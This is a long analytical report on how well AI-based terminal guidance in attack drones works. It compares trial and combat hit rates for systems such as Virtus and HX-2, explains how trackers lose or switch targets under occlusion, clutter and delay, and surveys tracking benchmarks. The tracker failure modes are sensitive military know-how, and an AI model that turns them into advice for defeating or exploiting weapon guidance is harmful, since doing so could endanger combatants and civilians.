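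This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's statement, only a few months earlier, that software could recognise targets at an average distance of 1 km in combat. The two sources may describe different drones, and a cheap analogue camera shows far less detail than a good digital one. CSIS also says that target recognition works well in controlled environments but becomes less precise and adaptable in a real war.

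The trial of September 2026 is evidence that the technology has improved since 2025. Six teams passed, although the organisers required a moving target and a distance of at least 500 metres, both of which the manufacturer had said were a problem. The teams' drones were larger than many FPV drones and may have carried better cameras. Still, the 2025 assessment is out of date as evidence that the software can't follow a moving vehicle at that distance.

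The Institute also describes a failure of Russia's Lancet-3, a loitering munition, which is a drone that can circle over an area before diving on a target. In footage published in January 2024, one locked on to an armoured vehicle but turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. This looks like a guidance failure in the strict sense, because the weapon reached the area and accepted a target but hit something else. One video can't show how common the problem was, but Breaking Defense reports that Russia appears to have abandoned the Lancet's automatic final approach afterwards, which at least suggests that this was not a single accident.

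The Swedish demonstration of January 2026 involved a harder task, because the software chose its own target, but the conditions were favourable. TechRadar reports that the drone kept a continuous connection, so the flight doesn't show that the software would work reliably under jamming. The snow on the range could also have made an armoured vehicle easier to see than mud or trees would have, depending on the vehicle's paint and whether it was covered in snow too.

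### Virtus in Kenya and Germany

The European press has closely covered two new loitering munitions, Virtus from the German company Stark and the HX-2 from its rival Helsing. Each has had both very good and very bad results within a few months.

In October 2025, Stark brought four Virtus drones to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, and launched two. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* quotes an unnamed source who said both missed "considerably". DroneXL (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports no legitimate hits in four strike attempts across the British exercise and trials in Germany.

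A Stark spokesperson responded in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* that the exercises were experimental and that the company had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. Both accounts could be true, since a drone can complete a mission without attempting a strike, but successful flights don't change the number of hits.

Neither Resilience Media nor Militarnyi explains the four misses, so they can't be counted as failures of terminal guidance. The teams in Kenya worked in 35-degree heat and torrential rain, and the battery of one Virtus caught fire. Resilience Media reports that this apparently happened in mid-air, in which case it might have caused the miss. The Financial Times, as quoted by Militarnyi, says the battery caught fire on impact, which would rule that out. Without published flight data, a navigation error, a power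 failure and a tracker that followed the wrong object are all possible.

In December 2025, however, General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, said that both Virtus and the HX-2 had shown a more than 90% probability of destroying their targets in recent tests. Kohanets and Frolova, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, trace his statement to a report by Defence Express. Footage from the Altmark training centre shows the drones homing in on a truck-sized target, according to DroneXL (2025). In February 2026, the German parliament's budget committee approved framework agreements with the makers of both drones.

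Stark may well have fixed serious faults between October and December. The later tests could also have been easier, or the scorers may have counted attempts differently. Breuer had access to better information than the newspapers, but he was defending a purchase his forces wanted. His figure would be more convincing with the number of launches and a description of the targets' surroundings.

Failures like those in Kenya may also be more common than the public record suggests. One of Resilience Media's sources said that an established arms manufacturer might have the same problems but find and fix them privately at its own test centre. A British defence ministry source found it refreshing to see real range tests instead of claims that are hard to verify. If companies that test in front of outsiders get bad headlines while their competitors test in private, press coverage will give a misleading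 picture of which products are reliable.

### The HX-2 in an exercise and at the front

The HX-2 drone offers the closest thing to a comparison between controlled conditions and combat. It hit 15 of 17 targets (88%) in a military exercise in Lithuania, according to Razom UA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. In Ukraine it hit 5 of 14 (36%), according to a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry. The German newspaper WELT obtained the document, and Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* summarises it.

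Several faults unrelated to tracking probably contributed to the hit rate falling by more than half in combat. WELT's investigation identified unstable video transmission, limited ability to acquire targets and rigid touch controls, and found that Russian air defences were mostly not to blame. Unstable video affects the operator, who has to find the target before any software can follow it, and the awkward controls are a flaw in the ground station's design. Only the limited target acquisition suggests a problem with the guidance system, and a poor camera could also explain it.

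Some of the drones had problems before terminal guidance came into use. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the HX-2 had take-off problems in frontline testing. Razom UA adds that only 25% of the drones in one Ukrainian unit's trials could take off. If the 14 cases in the WELT document included failed take-offs, the 36% figure would partly reflect the reliability of the launch system.

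Bloomberg's sources also said that the drones lacked some of the AI components intended for autonomous control. If the terminal guidance was among the missing components, a miss by one of these drones would not show how well the guidance works. The miss would still be a serious failure of the product, because a buyer pays for the whole weapon.

Helsing said it did not know of the presentation on which Bloomberg relied, and it rejected the claim that the HX-2 often fails at take-off. In a statement quoted by the Kyiv Post, the company said it was confident that the drone's test performance "will translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield", including under electronic warfare. The 5 hits in 14 count against that prediction, at least for the drones Ukraine received.

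It is unclear how much of the HX-2's software Ukrainian crews use. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that Helsing said Ukraine would leave automatic target recognition unused, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. But DW, the German broadcaster, reports that artificial intelligence handles target acquisition for a crew flying the HX-2 in the Donbas. This may mean that the software locks on to an object the pilot has chosen, or practice may have changed since Helsing spoke to Janes. If the recognition function was off, combat results can't show whether it can distinguish a military truck from a civilian one.

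The gap between 88% in Lithuania and 36% in Ukraine is therefore a poor estimate of how much clutter, occlusion or traffic degrades tracking. Those conditions may have caused some of the misses, but a drone with bad video and missing software would probably also do badly against a single truck in an empty field.

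## How do clutter, occlusion and moving traffic make tracking fail?

Combat reports like those on the HX-2 rarely show what the tracker was doing when a drone missed. Studies on recorded video are more informative because researchers can see when the tracker's bounding box left the target and what it moved to. Most of these studies don't involve weapons, but the tracking problem is the same.

A typical tracker stores what its target looks like and where it last was. In each new image it searches the area around that position for the best match to the stored appearance, puts a box there, and then usually updates its memory from the result. Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *When Trackers Fail*, write this as a loop:

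$$\text{result}_t = \text{tracker}(\text{image}_t,\ \text{memory}_{t-1})$$

The tracker then stores its result in memory for the next frame, where it uses any mistake as evidence. Xiao, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking* that errors from a sudden change in the picture can therefore persist to the end of a video.

### What easy conditions remove

If there is only one vehicle on the range, software that can only follow "a dark shape about the size of a truck" will score as well as software that can tell two similar trucks apart. Many research videos are easy too. Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, went through 808 videos from standard test sets and kept 180 in which lookalikes were present for at least a third of the frames. They argue that because modern trackers do so well on the easy videos,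 those videos dominate the total score and hide differences in how trackers handle lookalikes.

In good light, a visible-light camera gets strong contrast between the target and the ground, and can use short exposures that keep moving objects sharp. At dusk the image becomes noisier and more blurred, and colours fade. A drone with a thermal camera can switch to it, and heat sensors sometimes work better at night than by day, but the switch is difficult for the tracker. Xiao and colleagues explain that the colours and much of the texture disappear, and the whole picture jumps because the two cameras sit in different places on the drone. The stored daylight appearance is then a poor guide to what the target looks like.

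A tracker with a clear line of sight sees the target in every frame and never has to predict where it went or find it again. *Learning Occlusion-Robust Vision Transformers for Real-Time UAV Tracking* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that buildings, trees and hills often hide targets from drones, which can't always fly around the obstacle, and that many recent trackers have no good way of handling this. This weakness wouldn't affect a tracker's results in a trial on open ground, and would affect them little on many standard drone videos. Borne and colleagues found occlusion in only about 20% of the videos in one widely used set, UAV123, and 12% in another, VTUAV. To test occlusion properly, they had to add artificial shapes that moved across the target.

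### How clutter blurs the target's edge

Many trackers score each place in the search area by how closely it resembles the target. On bare ground, the scores have one sharp peak, at the vehicle. Among parked cars, bushes and shadows, the scores may have several peaks of similar height, and a small change in light or viewing angle can make the wrong one the highest.

Clutter also makes it harder to tell where the target ends. The tracker's rectangular box usually doesn't fit the vehicle exactly, so the stored picture generally includes some background. Suppose a green truck drives along a hedge. If the box stretches to include some hedge, the tracker stores a picture with more hedge in it, and a box covering even more hedge will then match well. Over a few dozen frames, the box can slide off the truck without any sudden jump.

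The damage is often smaller. Videnović and colleagues distinguish lookalikes from repeating patterns within the target. When the tracker follows only one part of a larger object, these patterns mainly make the estimated position less accurate. A drone that aims at the wrong end of a long truck may still hit it. But if the tracker's box already contains a lot of background, the tracker has a worse description of the target when something else goes wrong.

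### How occlusion corrupts the stored appearance

A tracker has to keep updating its picture of the target, even though an update can store a mistake, because the target's appearance changes too much during an approach. A truck that starts as a speck ends up filling the screen, and it grows fastest near the end. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes nine seconds to close from 500 to 250 metres, during which the truck doubles in apparent width. The truck's apparent width also doubles between 20 and 10 metres, but in less than 0.4 seconds.

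Updating the stored picture of the target becomes risky when something covers part of the target. Suppose a bus hides the front half of a van. If the tracker still accepts the match, it stores a picture that is half bus. In the next image, a box slightly further onto the bus fits that picture about as well as the correct box. By the time the bus pulls away, the tracker may be following it instead of the van.

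*Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in drones that track other drones, where updates based on unreliable results can make the errors larger. Borne and colleagues let one of their trackers update its stored picture only when its confidence is high. This keeps out mistakes that lower the tracker's confidence, but not mistakes it makes while its confidence stays high.

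Full occlusion can make a tracker lose useful information even if it doesn't start following something else. SAM2, a widely used model that outlines objects in video, keeps the first frame, in which a user marked the target, and the six most recent frames. Videnović and colleagues note that it keeps replacing the recent frames even when the target is out of sight. At 30 frames per second, six frames last a fifth of a second, so SAM2 can lose every recent view of a van while the van is behind a single tree. It then has only the first frame to recognise the van by, and on a drone that frame may show the van from much further away.

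### Predicting where a hidden target will reappear

While the target is completely hidden, the tracker can only estimate where it has gone. A common method assumes that it keeps moving at the same velocity:

$$\text{position}_k = \text{position}_{k-1} + \text{velocity}_{k-1}$$

Here velocity means the distance moved per time step. Borne and colleagues consider this assumption suitable for short intervals. Over longer ones the error can grow quickly, because the driver may brake or turn. If a vehicle slows with constant deceleration *a* after it disappears, the prediction after *t* seconds is wrong by

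$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

If a tracker assumes constant velocity while a van doing 36 km/h is out of sight and braking at 3 metres per second squared, its predicted position is off by 1.5 metres after one second, 6 metres after two and 13.5 metres after three. Doubling the time out of sight quadruples the error. Even if the van doesn't brake, a small mistake in its estimated speed causes an error that grows in proportion to time. Borne and colleagues also tried more elaborate assumptions about how targets accelerate, but these did worse than constant velocity in their tests. That is not very surprising, since a van's movement before it disappears may not show that the driver is about to stop at a crossing.

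The size of the error matters because trackers usually search only part of the image to save computing time. If the van reappears outside that part, the tracker won't detect it. A larger search area makes this less likely but also includes more objects that the tracker could mistake for the van.

### Lookalikes in the predicted place

On an empty road, a 6-metre error in the predicted position may not matter much, because the van is still the only vehicle nearby. In a queue, a car and the gap behind it take up about 7 metres, so the same error can put the predicted position on the next vehicle. If that vehicle is another white van, it matches both the target's stored appearance and its predicted position.

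In traffic, occlusions and lookalikes tend to occur together. When vehicles queue at a light, for example, a bus can hide the target van while similar vehicles wait nearby. Videnović and colleagues report that lookalikes are a particular problem when the target leaves the picture and comes back, and that the tracker often never recovers.

Crossing traffic can make a tracker switch targets even without a long occlusion. When two similar cars pass close to each other, their outlines merge briefly before separating. If the cars are travelling in opposite directions at a steady speed, their motion helps the tracker tell them apart. Motion helps much less if both slow down at a junction, and the tracker may then follow either car.

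### Fast movement and late results

A target's movement across the image combines its own motion with the camera's, so even a parked car moves quickly across the image when the drone turns. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view and its image is 1,280 pixels wide, a turn of 60 degrees per second shifts the scene by roughly 85 pixels in a tenth of a second. That is about twice the width of a car that spans 40 pixels.

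For *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues filmed traffic and pedestrians from a drone flown with deliberately abrupt manoeuvres. An object's bounding box in one frame often overlapped little or not at all with its box in the next. The manoeuvres also blurred the images and sometimes pushed objects out of view. When those objects returned, they often appeared at a different size and from a different angle, which made them harder to recognise.

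Processing delay widens the gap between the box and the target. If a tracker handles ten images per second, about the speed Borne and colleagues measured on a small computer, each result is already a tenth of a second old when it arrives, and the drone must use it for another tenth until the next one is ready. In the turn described above, the box could be up to 170 pixels behind the target. The tracker also skips the frames between the images it processes, so it may miss almost all of the moment when two cars pass each other.

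### Why confidence can stay high after a target switch

Most trackers produce a confidence score, and a drone could abort when the score is low. But the score generally reflects how well the best match fits the stored appearance, not the probability that it is the same object. A second van of the same model and colour may fit just as well as the first, and the fit may even improve once the tracker starts updating the stored appearance from the second van.

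SAM2 shows how a tracker could switch from its target to a lookalike with little warning. In each frame, it draws three possible outlines of the target and outputs the one with the highest predicted accuracy. Videnović and colleagues found that shortly before a failure, one of the rejected outlines already includes the lookalike. If that outline later scores slightly higher than the correct one, SAM2 switches to the wrong object. The reported score may hardly change, because it is always the highest of the three.

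Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, warn that a tracker's confidence can remain "deceptively high" after it has drifted, especially in clutter. One measure they test divides the current confidence score by the average over the last ten frames, so a sudden drop stands out. But if the tracker has switched to the wrong van, after ten frames (a third of a second at 30 frames per second) the average consists entirely of scores for that van, and the ratio returns to normal.

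The paper's own method adds up signs of failure over many frames and limits the rate of false alarms. In a live flight the target's true position isn't available, so the method has to rely on the tracker's internal scores. If these scores stay high after the tracker switches to the wrong object, the method has little evidence of failure to add up.

Bundele and colleagues report that the confidence score of SAM3, SAM2's successor, often fluctuates during a switch or partial occlusion. They used these fluctuations, among other signs, to decide when a second AI model should use earlier images to check whether SAM3 was still on the target. Fluctuations led to 53 corrections, 42 of which improved the result.

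The second model is still far from a reliable alarm. Where the target was in view, it caught only 60% of the tracking errors it checked. The system also skips the check whenever SAM3's current confidence is high, so it would miss a switch to another object if confidence stayed high. Of the system's 88 corrections, 17 moved the box off the right object. The videos featured abrupt scene changes rather than drone flights, so these figures may not apply to a drone. The full system is also too slow for live use. It took 72 seconds per video on a data-centre processor, compared with 12 for SAM3 alone.

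Borne and colleagues use a simpler check that discards a result if confidence has been low for several frames or drops suddenly. They acknowledge that the check misses wrong results with high confidence, and call this a common issue for any visual tracker.

### How the difficulties combine

A tracker can handle each difficulty fairly well and still fail often when there are many of them. Suppose that during one approach the target disappears three times, and the tracker has a 0.9 chance of re-acquiring it each time. It also encounters five lookalikes, each with a 0.05 chance of causing a target switch. If all eight events are independent, the chance that the tracker still has the right target at the end is

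$$0.9^3 \times 0.95^5 \approx 0.729 \times 0.774 \approx 0.56$$

The tracker fails in about 44% of such approaches. On a range with one vehicle in plain view, none of the eight events would occur, and the same software might rarely fail.

The independence assumed in this calculation is usually false. One reason is that difficulties make each other worse. The 0.9 might come from tests with a lone target, and the 0.05 from tests in which the target stayed visible. Now suppose that three of the five lookalikes are right beside the target as it reappears. Multiplying the separate figures gives the tracker a 0.855 chance of getting through each of these moments (0.9 × 0.95). If the real chance is 0.6, its chance of keeping the target to the end is

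$$0.6^3 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.19$$

Errors can also carry over from one occlusion to the next. If a tracker re-acquires the van after the first occlusion but has stored an image of part of a bus in its memory, it will probably do worse at the second.

Ye and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation when they ran 11 trackers that follow many objects at once and counted how often each confused one object's identity with another's. The trackers made the most identity errors in videos of an overpass and a campus entrance, where complicated camera movement coincided with long occlusions and small objects. They made far fewer in a video with sparser traffic. Correcting for camera movement cut one tracker's errors across the test videos from 1,123 to 583, and helped most where occlusion and small objects were also present. But seven test videos are too few to separate the causes,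 and a crowded scene also has more objects to confuse.

Another reason is that light and weather affect a whole approach at once. Suppose half of all approaches take place on clear days, with a 0.99 chance of re-acquisition and a 0.01 chance of a switch at each lookalike. The other half take place at dusk, when the chances are 0.81 and 0.09. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.05, but the results are very different:

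| Approaches | Chance of re-acquiring the target | Chance of a switch per lookalike | Chance of keeping the target to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Dusk | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| All, with half in each | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

The overall figure of 0.63 is higher than the 0.56 calculated by assuming independence, so that assumption can also make a tracker look worse than it is on average. But a commander who plans to use the drone at dusk needs the dusk figure, which is 0.33.

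### What changes in a city

In an empty field, a tracker that loses its vehicle has little else to follow. The tracking box drifts onto grass, or the drone flies straight on and hits the ground. In a city street, the objects near the target are mostly other vehicles, people and buildings, so the drone is much more likely to hit one of them after the same error.

The hit rate may not show this difference. The tracking studies don't count strikes, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, both on the range and in the street, the tracker loses its target in 20 of 100 approaches and the drone hits the intended target in the other 80. On the range, all 20 failures are misses. In the street, the tracking box might move to another vehicle in 12 of the 20, and the drone might hit that vehicle each time. The hit rate is 80% in both places, but the wrong-target rate is zero on the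 range and 12% in the street. A real street would probably cause more tracking failures too.

A miss is also more dangerous in a city. If the software reports a lost target and the drone continues on its last course, it may hit a shop front or a bus stop. Aborting is safer if the drone can climb away, but it still needs somewhere to come down.

Target switches are harder to guard against because the software doesn't report a loss. The American directive's rule about ending an engagement that can't be completed as intended helps little if the software keeps following the wrong van within the permitted time and area. An operator with a working video link might notice the mistake, but not if the link has failed.

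The risk also depends on what the target looks like. Few vehicles on a city street look like a tank once the drone is close enough to show its shape, but from 500 metres a tank may be a small dark patch that a tracker could confuse with a lorry. Armed forces also use pickup trucks and vans, which look like many other vehicles at any distance, and in a city most of those vehicles belong to civilians.

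## How much does performance fall when conditions become harder?

Reports from trials and combat rarely include details of how hard the conditions were, so the best public measurements of the drop in performance come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of videos in which people have marked the target's true position, so anyone can run a tracker on them and compare scores. The most informative comparisons use the same tracker and change only the conditions.

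### The same tracker under four conditions

Borne and colleagues ran OSTrack, a research tracker, on the drone videos of UAV123, then made the test harder in two ways. They added artificial shapes that slid across the target to create occlusion. They also limited the tracker to ten images per second (10 Hz) and delivered each result one step late, to imitate a small computer on a drone.

| Conditions | Success rate | Normalised time to first failure |
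|---|---|---|
| Original videos, every frame processed without delay | 82.8% | 0.795 |
| Artificial occlusions added | 75.9% | 0.727 |
| Processing at 10 Hz, with its delay | 63.9% | 0.562 |
| Both | 57.9% | 0.509 |

Slow processing lowered the success rate by 18.9 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points for the occlusions. The tracker still scored 80.1% on the original videos when it handled 30 images per second and each result came one frame late. Most of the loss therefore appears only when the computer is too slow to keep up with the camera.

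The combined loss was 24.9 points, slightly less than the 25.8-point sum of the two losses measured separately, so these averages show no sign that the difficulties made each other worse. That may be because the artificial shapes moved partly at random and so were no more likely to cover the target when a similar vehicle was beside it. In a traffic queue, occlusion is more likely at those times.

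The 6.9-point drop also depends on how the researchers designed the test. They set by hand when each occlusion began and ended, and longer occlusions would probably have caused a larger drop. Frames in which a shape covers the target are still scored against its true position, so the tracker scores in them only if it guesses where the target is. The test was mild in one respect, because a tracker is less likely to start following a plain ellipse than a passing van.

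The harder conditions also separated two trackers that had performed similarly. On the original videos, OSTrack and a second tracker, MixFormerV2, had almost the same time to first failure (0.795 and 0.791). With occlusions and slow processing, OSTrack scored 0.509 and MixFormerV2 scored 0.445. MixFormerV2 still had the higher success rate, 60.8% against 57.9%, so it lost the target earlier but spent more frames on it overall. It had also led on success rate on the original videos (84.3% against 82.8%), and a buyer could not have predicted from the original scores that it would lose its target so much sooner than OSTrack under harder conditions.

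On another set of drone videos, VTUAV, slowing OSTrack to 10 Hz lowered its success rate by only 1.4 points, from 74.2% to 72.8%, compared with a loss of 19 points on the previous benchmark. Borne and colleagues think the drop was small mainly because VTUAV marks the target's true position only in every tenth frame, so a tracker can lose the target and recover it between two marked frames.

Even in a careful simulation, improvements can appear that don't carry over to real hardware. OSTrack's success rate on an actual onboard computer was 58.6%, close to the simulated 57.9% for the same occluded videos. But Borne and colleagues also extended each tracker with a system to help it handle occlusions and slow processing. In simulation, this raised OSTrack's success rate from 57.9% to 65.8% and MixFormerV2's from 60.8% to 64.7%. On the real computer, it left OSTrack's almost unchanged (58.6% without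 the extension, 58.4% with it) and lowered MixFormerV2's from 63.8% to 59.7%. The researchers suspect the cause was delays in passing data between parts of the program, which their simulation left out.

### Fast motion, occlusion and lookalikes

Borne and colleagues also broke down the results at 10 Hz on the occluded videos by the kind of difficulty in each video.

| Videos with | OSTrack success rate | OSTrack time to first failure | MixFormerV2 success rate | MixFormerV2 time to first failure |
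|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes | 67.8% | 0.606 | 70.3% | 0.506 |
| Occlusion | 50.2% | 0.434 | 52.9% | 0.370 |
| Fast motion | 32.0% | 0.161 | 36.2% | 0.149 |
| All videos | 57.9% | 0.509 | 60.8% | 0.445 |

Both trackers did better on videos with lookalikes than on the whole set, which is surprising given how often researchers blame lookalikes for tracking failures. But this doesn't show that a second van beside the target is harmless, because the lookalikes may never have come near the target, and those videos may have been easier in other ways, such as having larger or slower targets.

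Fast motion was by far the hardest condition. Some of the drop in performance probably comes from slow processing, since delay matters most when the target moves quickly. The breakdown covers only the 10 Hz test, so it can't show how much better the trackers would have done on the same videos with a faster computer.

A benchmark's overall score depends on how many of its videos contain each difficulty. Suppose all videos are equally long, and a tracker succeeds in 90% of frames in videos without occlusion and 50% in videos with it. If one video in five has occlusion, about the share in the original UAV123, the overall success rate is 82%. If four in five have it, as might happen in a city with many trees and buses, the same tracker's rate is 58%.

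### When the target disappears completely

*VL-UniTrack* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for videos in which the target is completely hidden. The benchmark has more than 200 pairs of videos, each pair showing the same target, such as a person or vehicle, from a drone and from the ground at the same time. The success scores are averages over many overlap thresholds, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages for OSTrack above.

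| Tracker | All videos | Full occlusion | Target out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-UniTrack | 0.711 | 0.552 | 0.798 |
| XTrack | 0.683 | 0.464 | 0.643 |
| UNTrack | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.665 |
| SSTrack | 0.657 | 0.487 | 0.696 |
| TransMDOT | 0.637 | 0.472 | 0.714 |
| MITracker | 0.595 | 0.510 | 0.636 |
| CRM | 0.515 | 0.395 | 0.451 |

Under full occlusion, all seven trackers scored between 14% (MITracker) and 32% (XTrack) below their overall scores. XTrack fell from second place to sixth, and MITracker rose from sixth to second, so the overall ranking would have been a poor guide to choosing a tracker for a wooded area.

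Four of the seven trackers scored higher on the out-of-view videos, in which the target leaves the picture, than they did overall. One explanation is that when the target leaves one camera's view, the other camera may still show it, and VL-UniTrack combines the two views. As with the lookalikes, these videos may also have been easier in other ways.

An attack drone working alone has no second camera on the ground, so VL-UniTrack's score of 0.552 is probably higher than the same software would get from the drone's view alone. Xu and colleagues found that the tracker could drift when both cameras lost the target or had a poor view of it at the same time. A drone with one camera faces a similar problem whenever a tree blocks its view.

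The study also tested whether the software's confidence scores could identify the more accurate view. The view with the higher score was more accurate in only 66% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the views differed substantially in accuracy, the figure rose to 74%. So a tracker's confidence gives some indication of its accuracy, but using it to identify the less accurate view would often give the wrong answer.

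### Identity switches in traffic

DynUAV, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues built from abrupt drone flights, measures how often trackers confuse one object with another. All 11 trackers tested used the same object detection program, so their results differ mostly because of how they linked objects between frames. Across seven test videos, the best tracker, TrackTrack, made 256 of these identity switches, while the worst, U2MOT, made 6,452.

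To judge whether 256 is a lot, a reader needs to know how many chances there were to make a mistake. The study's combined accuracy score makes it possible to work this out:

$$\text{combined accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed objects} + \text{false detections} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true boxes}}$$

TrackTrack scored 66.95%, with 71,034 missed objects and 15,617 false detections, counting each object separately in every frame. That implies about 263,000 true boxes, so TrackTrack made roughly one identity switch per 1,000 boxes, and U2MOT made one per 41. A typical DynUAV video has about 1,800 frames, so at TrackTrack's rate, an object in view throughout would have about two switches. But the switches were concentrated in the most difficult videos, and many objects would have had none.

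Identity switches barely affect the combined accuracy score. They made up only 0.3% of TrackTrack's mistakes, because missed objects are so much more common. StrongSORT had the highest score, 68.2%, although it made more than five times as many switches as TrackTrack. That may be acceptable in a traffic survey, but the score is a poor guide for weapons, where a switch can mean hitting the wrong vehicle.

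Ye and colleagues also compared the results with the same trackers' scores on older benchmarks. For keeping identities consistent, trackers scored 8 to 19 points lower out of 100 on DynUAV than on MOT17, which has smoother camera work, and 6 to 18 points lower than on MOT20, which shows extremely crowded scenes. But the five trackers with scores on DanceTrack, which shows dancers who look very similar, scored 3 to 16 points higher on DynUAV. Lookalikes that constantly cross paths can evidently be harder to track than fast camera movement, although fast motion was the much harder condition in Borne and colleagues' results.

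These comparisons are rougher than the test of OSTrack because the benchmarks differ in much more than one condition. DynUAV's drone flew at 80 to 120 metres, and the average object covers about 0.12% of the picture, or a square roughly 49 pixels on each side. Some of the drop from MOT17 may therefore come from small objects rather than sudden movement. The trackers also follow everything in view at once, while guidance software may follow only one target. The switch rates show that some methods handle traffic far worse than others, but they aren't estimates of how often a drone would change targets.

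### Night flights and thermal cameras

DynUAV includes night videos but no separate score for them. Xiao and colleagues' benchmark for a related problem has 1,079 drone videos, filmed by day and night, in which the picture switches between a visible-light and a thermal camera. They scored nine trackers separately before and after the first switch in each test video. The trackers' average success rates over all overlap thresholds ranged from 68% to 73% before the switch and from 21% to 32% after it.

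This is the largest loss in any of these studies, even though all nine trackers had already trained on similar videos. But judging by the published scores, only about 15% of the frames came before the first switch, or the first three seconds of an average 21-second video. Trackers tend to lose targets over time, so some of the loss would probably have occurred without a switch.

The researchers retested five trackers on a second version of the benchmark, without the jump in the target's position that comes with each change of camera. Scores rose by 2 to 10 points but still reached only 35% to 41%, so the jump accounts for a limited part of the difficulty. The change in appearance probably explains much of the rest.

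None of this shows how well trackers work in the dark. A drone that used one thermal camera for the whole approach would not have to switch cameras, and its tracker might do nearly as well as by day. Buyers who want to know how well a tracker performs at night need tests that use the same camera on similar targets in daylight and after dark.

In the same study, ten trackers developed on other videos improved by 3 to 12 percentage points after training on part of the new collection. Their ranking also changed, with EVPTrack rising from 23.9% to 35.7% and overtaking TransT, which rose from 26.3% to 29.2%. The test videos came from the same collection as the training videos and showed the same types of drone, so part of the improvement might not carry over to a different camera or country.

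### What radar engineers learned in the 1990s

Radar engineers had to deal with the effect of familiar conditions much earlier. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) was an American programme to develop software to recognise vehicle types in aerial radar images. It tested the software under standard operating conditions, close to those in the training images, and under extended operating conditions, which differed from them in specified ways.

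*MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) describes conditions that can profoundly change how a vehicle looks to radar. The radar might view it from another angle, or something might partly hide it. The vehicle might also have its movable parts in another position, carry different equipment, or be a different version of the same type. The MSTAR programme chose these conditions to reflect real battlefields.

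Radar images are especially sensitive to some of these changes. In the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, Dudgeon (1998) explains that turning the radar beam by a few degrees barely changes a vehicle's outline but can rearrange the bright and dark spots in its image. Software that had memorised the spots might then fail to recognise the vehicle. Camera images don't have this problem, so the drop in performance in radar tests is a poor guide to the drop to expect with a camera.

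The number of possible combinations is a problem for any sensor. Dudgeon mentions turrets, hatches, fuel drums, toolboxes and canvas roofs as things that change a vehicle's appearance. Suppose engineers want one picture of a tank for every 5 degrees of viewing direction (72 directions), every 10 degrees of turret rotation (36 positions), and every combination of six removable items (64 combinations). They would need

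$$72 \times 36 \times 64 = 165{,}888$$

pictures of one tank, before they had considered trees, mud or other vehicles. No test can cover more than a small sample of these combinations. If the sample resembles the training images, software can score almost perfectly without being able to handle the rest.

According to Dudgeon, recognition could work well when the target's appearance was known, the background was uniform, and the target covered enough of the image, usually at least 50 to 100 pixels. It worked less well when targets varied or stood among many other man-made objects. Backgrounds were even harder to represent than targets because they vary more. Recognition would be much harder on a city street than on an empty range.

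Dudgeon also warned that running software over a large collection of images may give little insight into how it will perform in situations the collection doesn't include. Likewise, a million more frames of drone video in light traffic would make the score for light traffic more precise without showing how the software performs in a jam. He recommended a standard series of increasingly difficult test problems, which would show where performance starts to fall.

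Ross and Mossing (1999) describe how the MSTAR programme came to understand the importance of independent evaluation and helped to develop ways of assessing "extensibility", roughly the ability to cope with conditions beyond those in the training data. Current tracking research often lacks independent evaluation. The teams of Borne, Xu and Xiao each tested a system of their own alongside its rivals, and Xu's and Xiao's teams each reported that theirs had the best overall score. These results may be right, but developers know their own software best and can adjust it more thoroughly than a competitor's.

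### From benchmark scores to hits

The losses vary too much for a reader to use them to correct a hit rate from a test range. OSTrack's success rate fell by 8% of its original value with artificial occlusions, by 23% with slow processing, and by 30% with both. On the videos that switched cameras, the same tracker's score fell by 71% after the first switch. If a drone hits 90% of its targets on an empty range, cutting that figure by 30% gives 63%, but the benchmarks provide no basis for choosing 30% rather than 8% or 71%.

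Civilian videos differ from attacks in ways that could make the real loss in performance larger or smaller. The drones that filmed them hovered, circled and flew past, and most of their targets stayed fairly small in the frame. An attack drone flies at its target, so the target should be easier to see late in the approach, but its appearance also changes faster. Drivers in the videos had no reason to hide, but a military crew may park under trees or cover its vehicle with netting.

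Companies that sell guidance modules may also use trackers unlike OSTrack. A cheap module may have a much weaker computer than the one Borne and colleagues used, but its developers may have chosen a simpler tracker that runs faster, and they may have trained it on combat footage that university researchers can't get. A benchmark score for a research tracker is therefore better evidence of how hard the conditions are than of how well a particular product works.

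A frame score would not give a hit rate, even with the right software and suitable videos. The time to first failure comes closer because it puts an upper limit on how often the tracker held its target to the end. A video scores 1 on this measure only if the tracker never loses the target, so the share of such videos can't exceed the average score. OSTrack averaged 0.509 with occlusions and slow processing, so it held the target throughout in at most 51% of the videos. On the original videos without delay, the limit was 80%.

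The true share could be far below the limit. An average of about 0.5 could mean the tracker followed half the targets to the end and lost the other half immediately, or that it lost every target halfway through. If the videos were attacks on moving vehicles, about half the attacks might succeed in the first case and hardly any in the second. Researchers could show which case applies by publishing the score for each video as well as the average.

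## Why have weapons tests so often been easier than combat?

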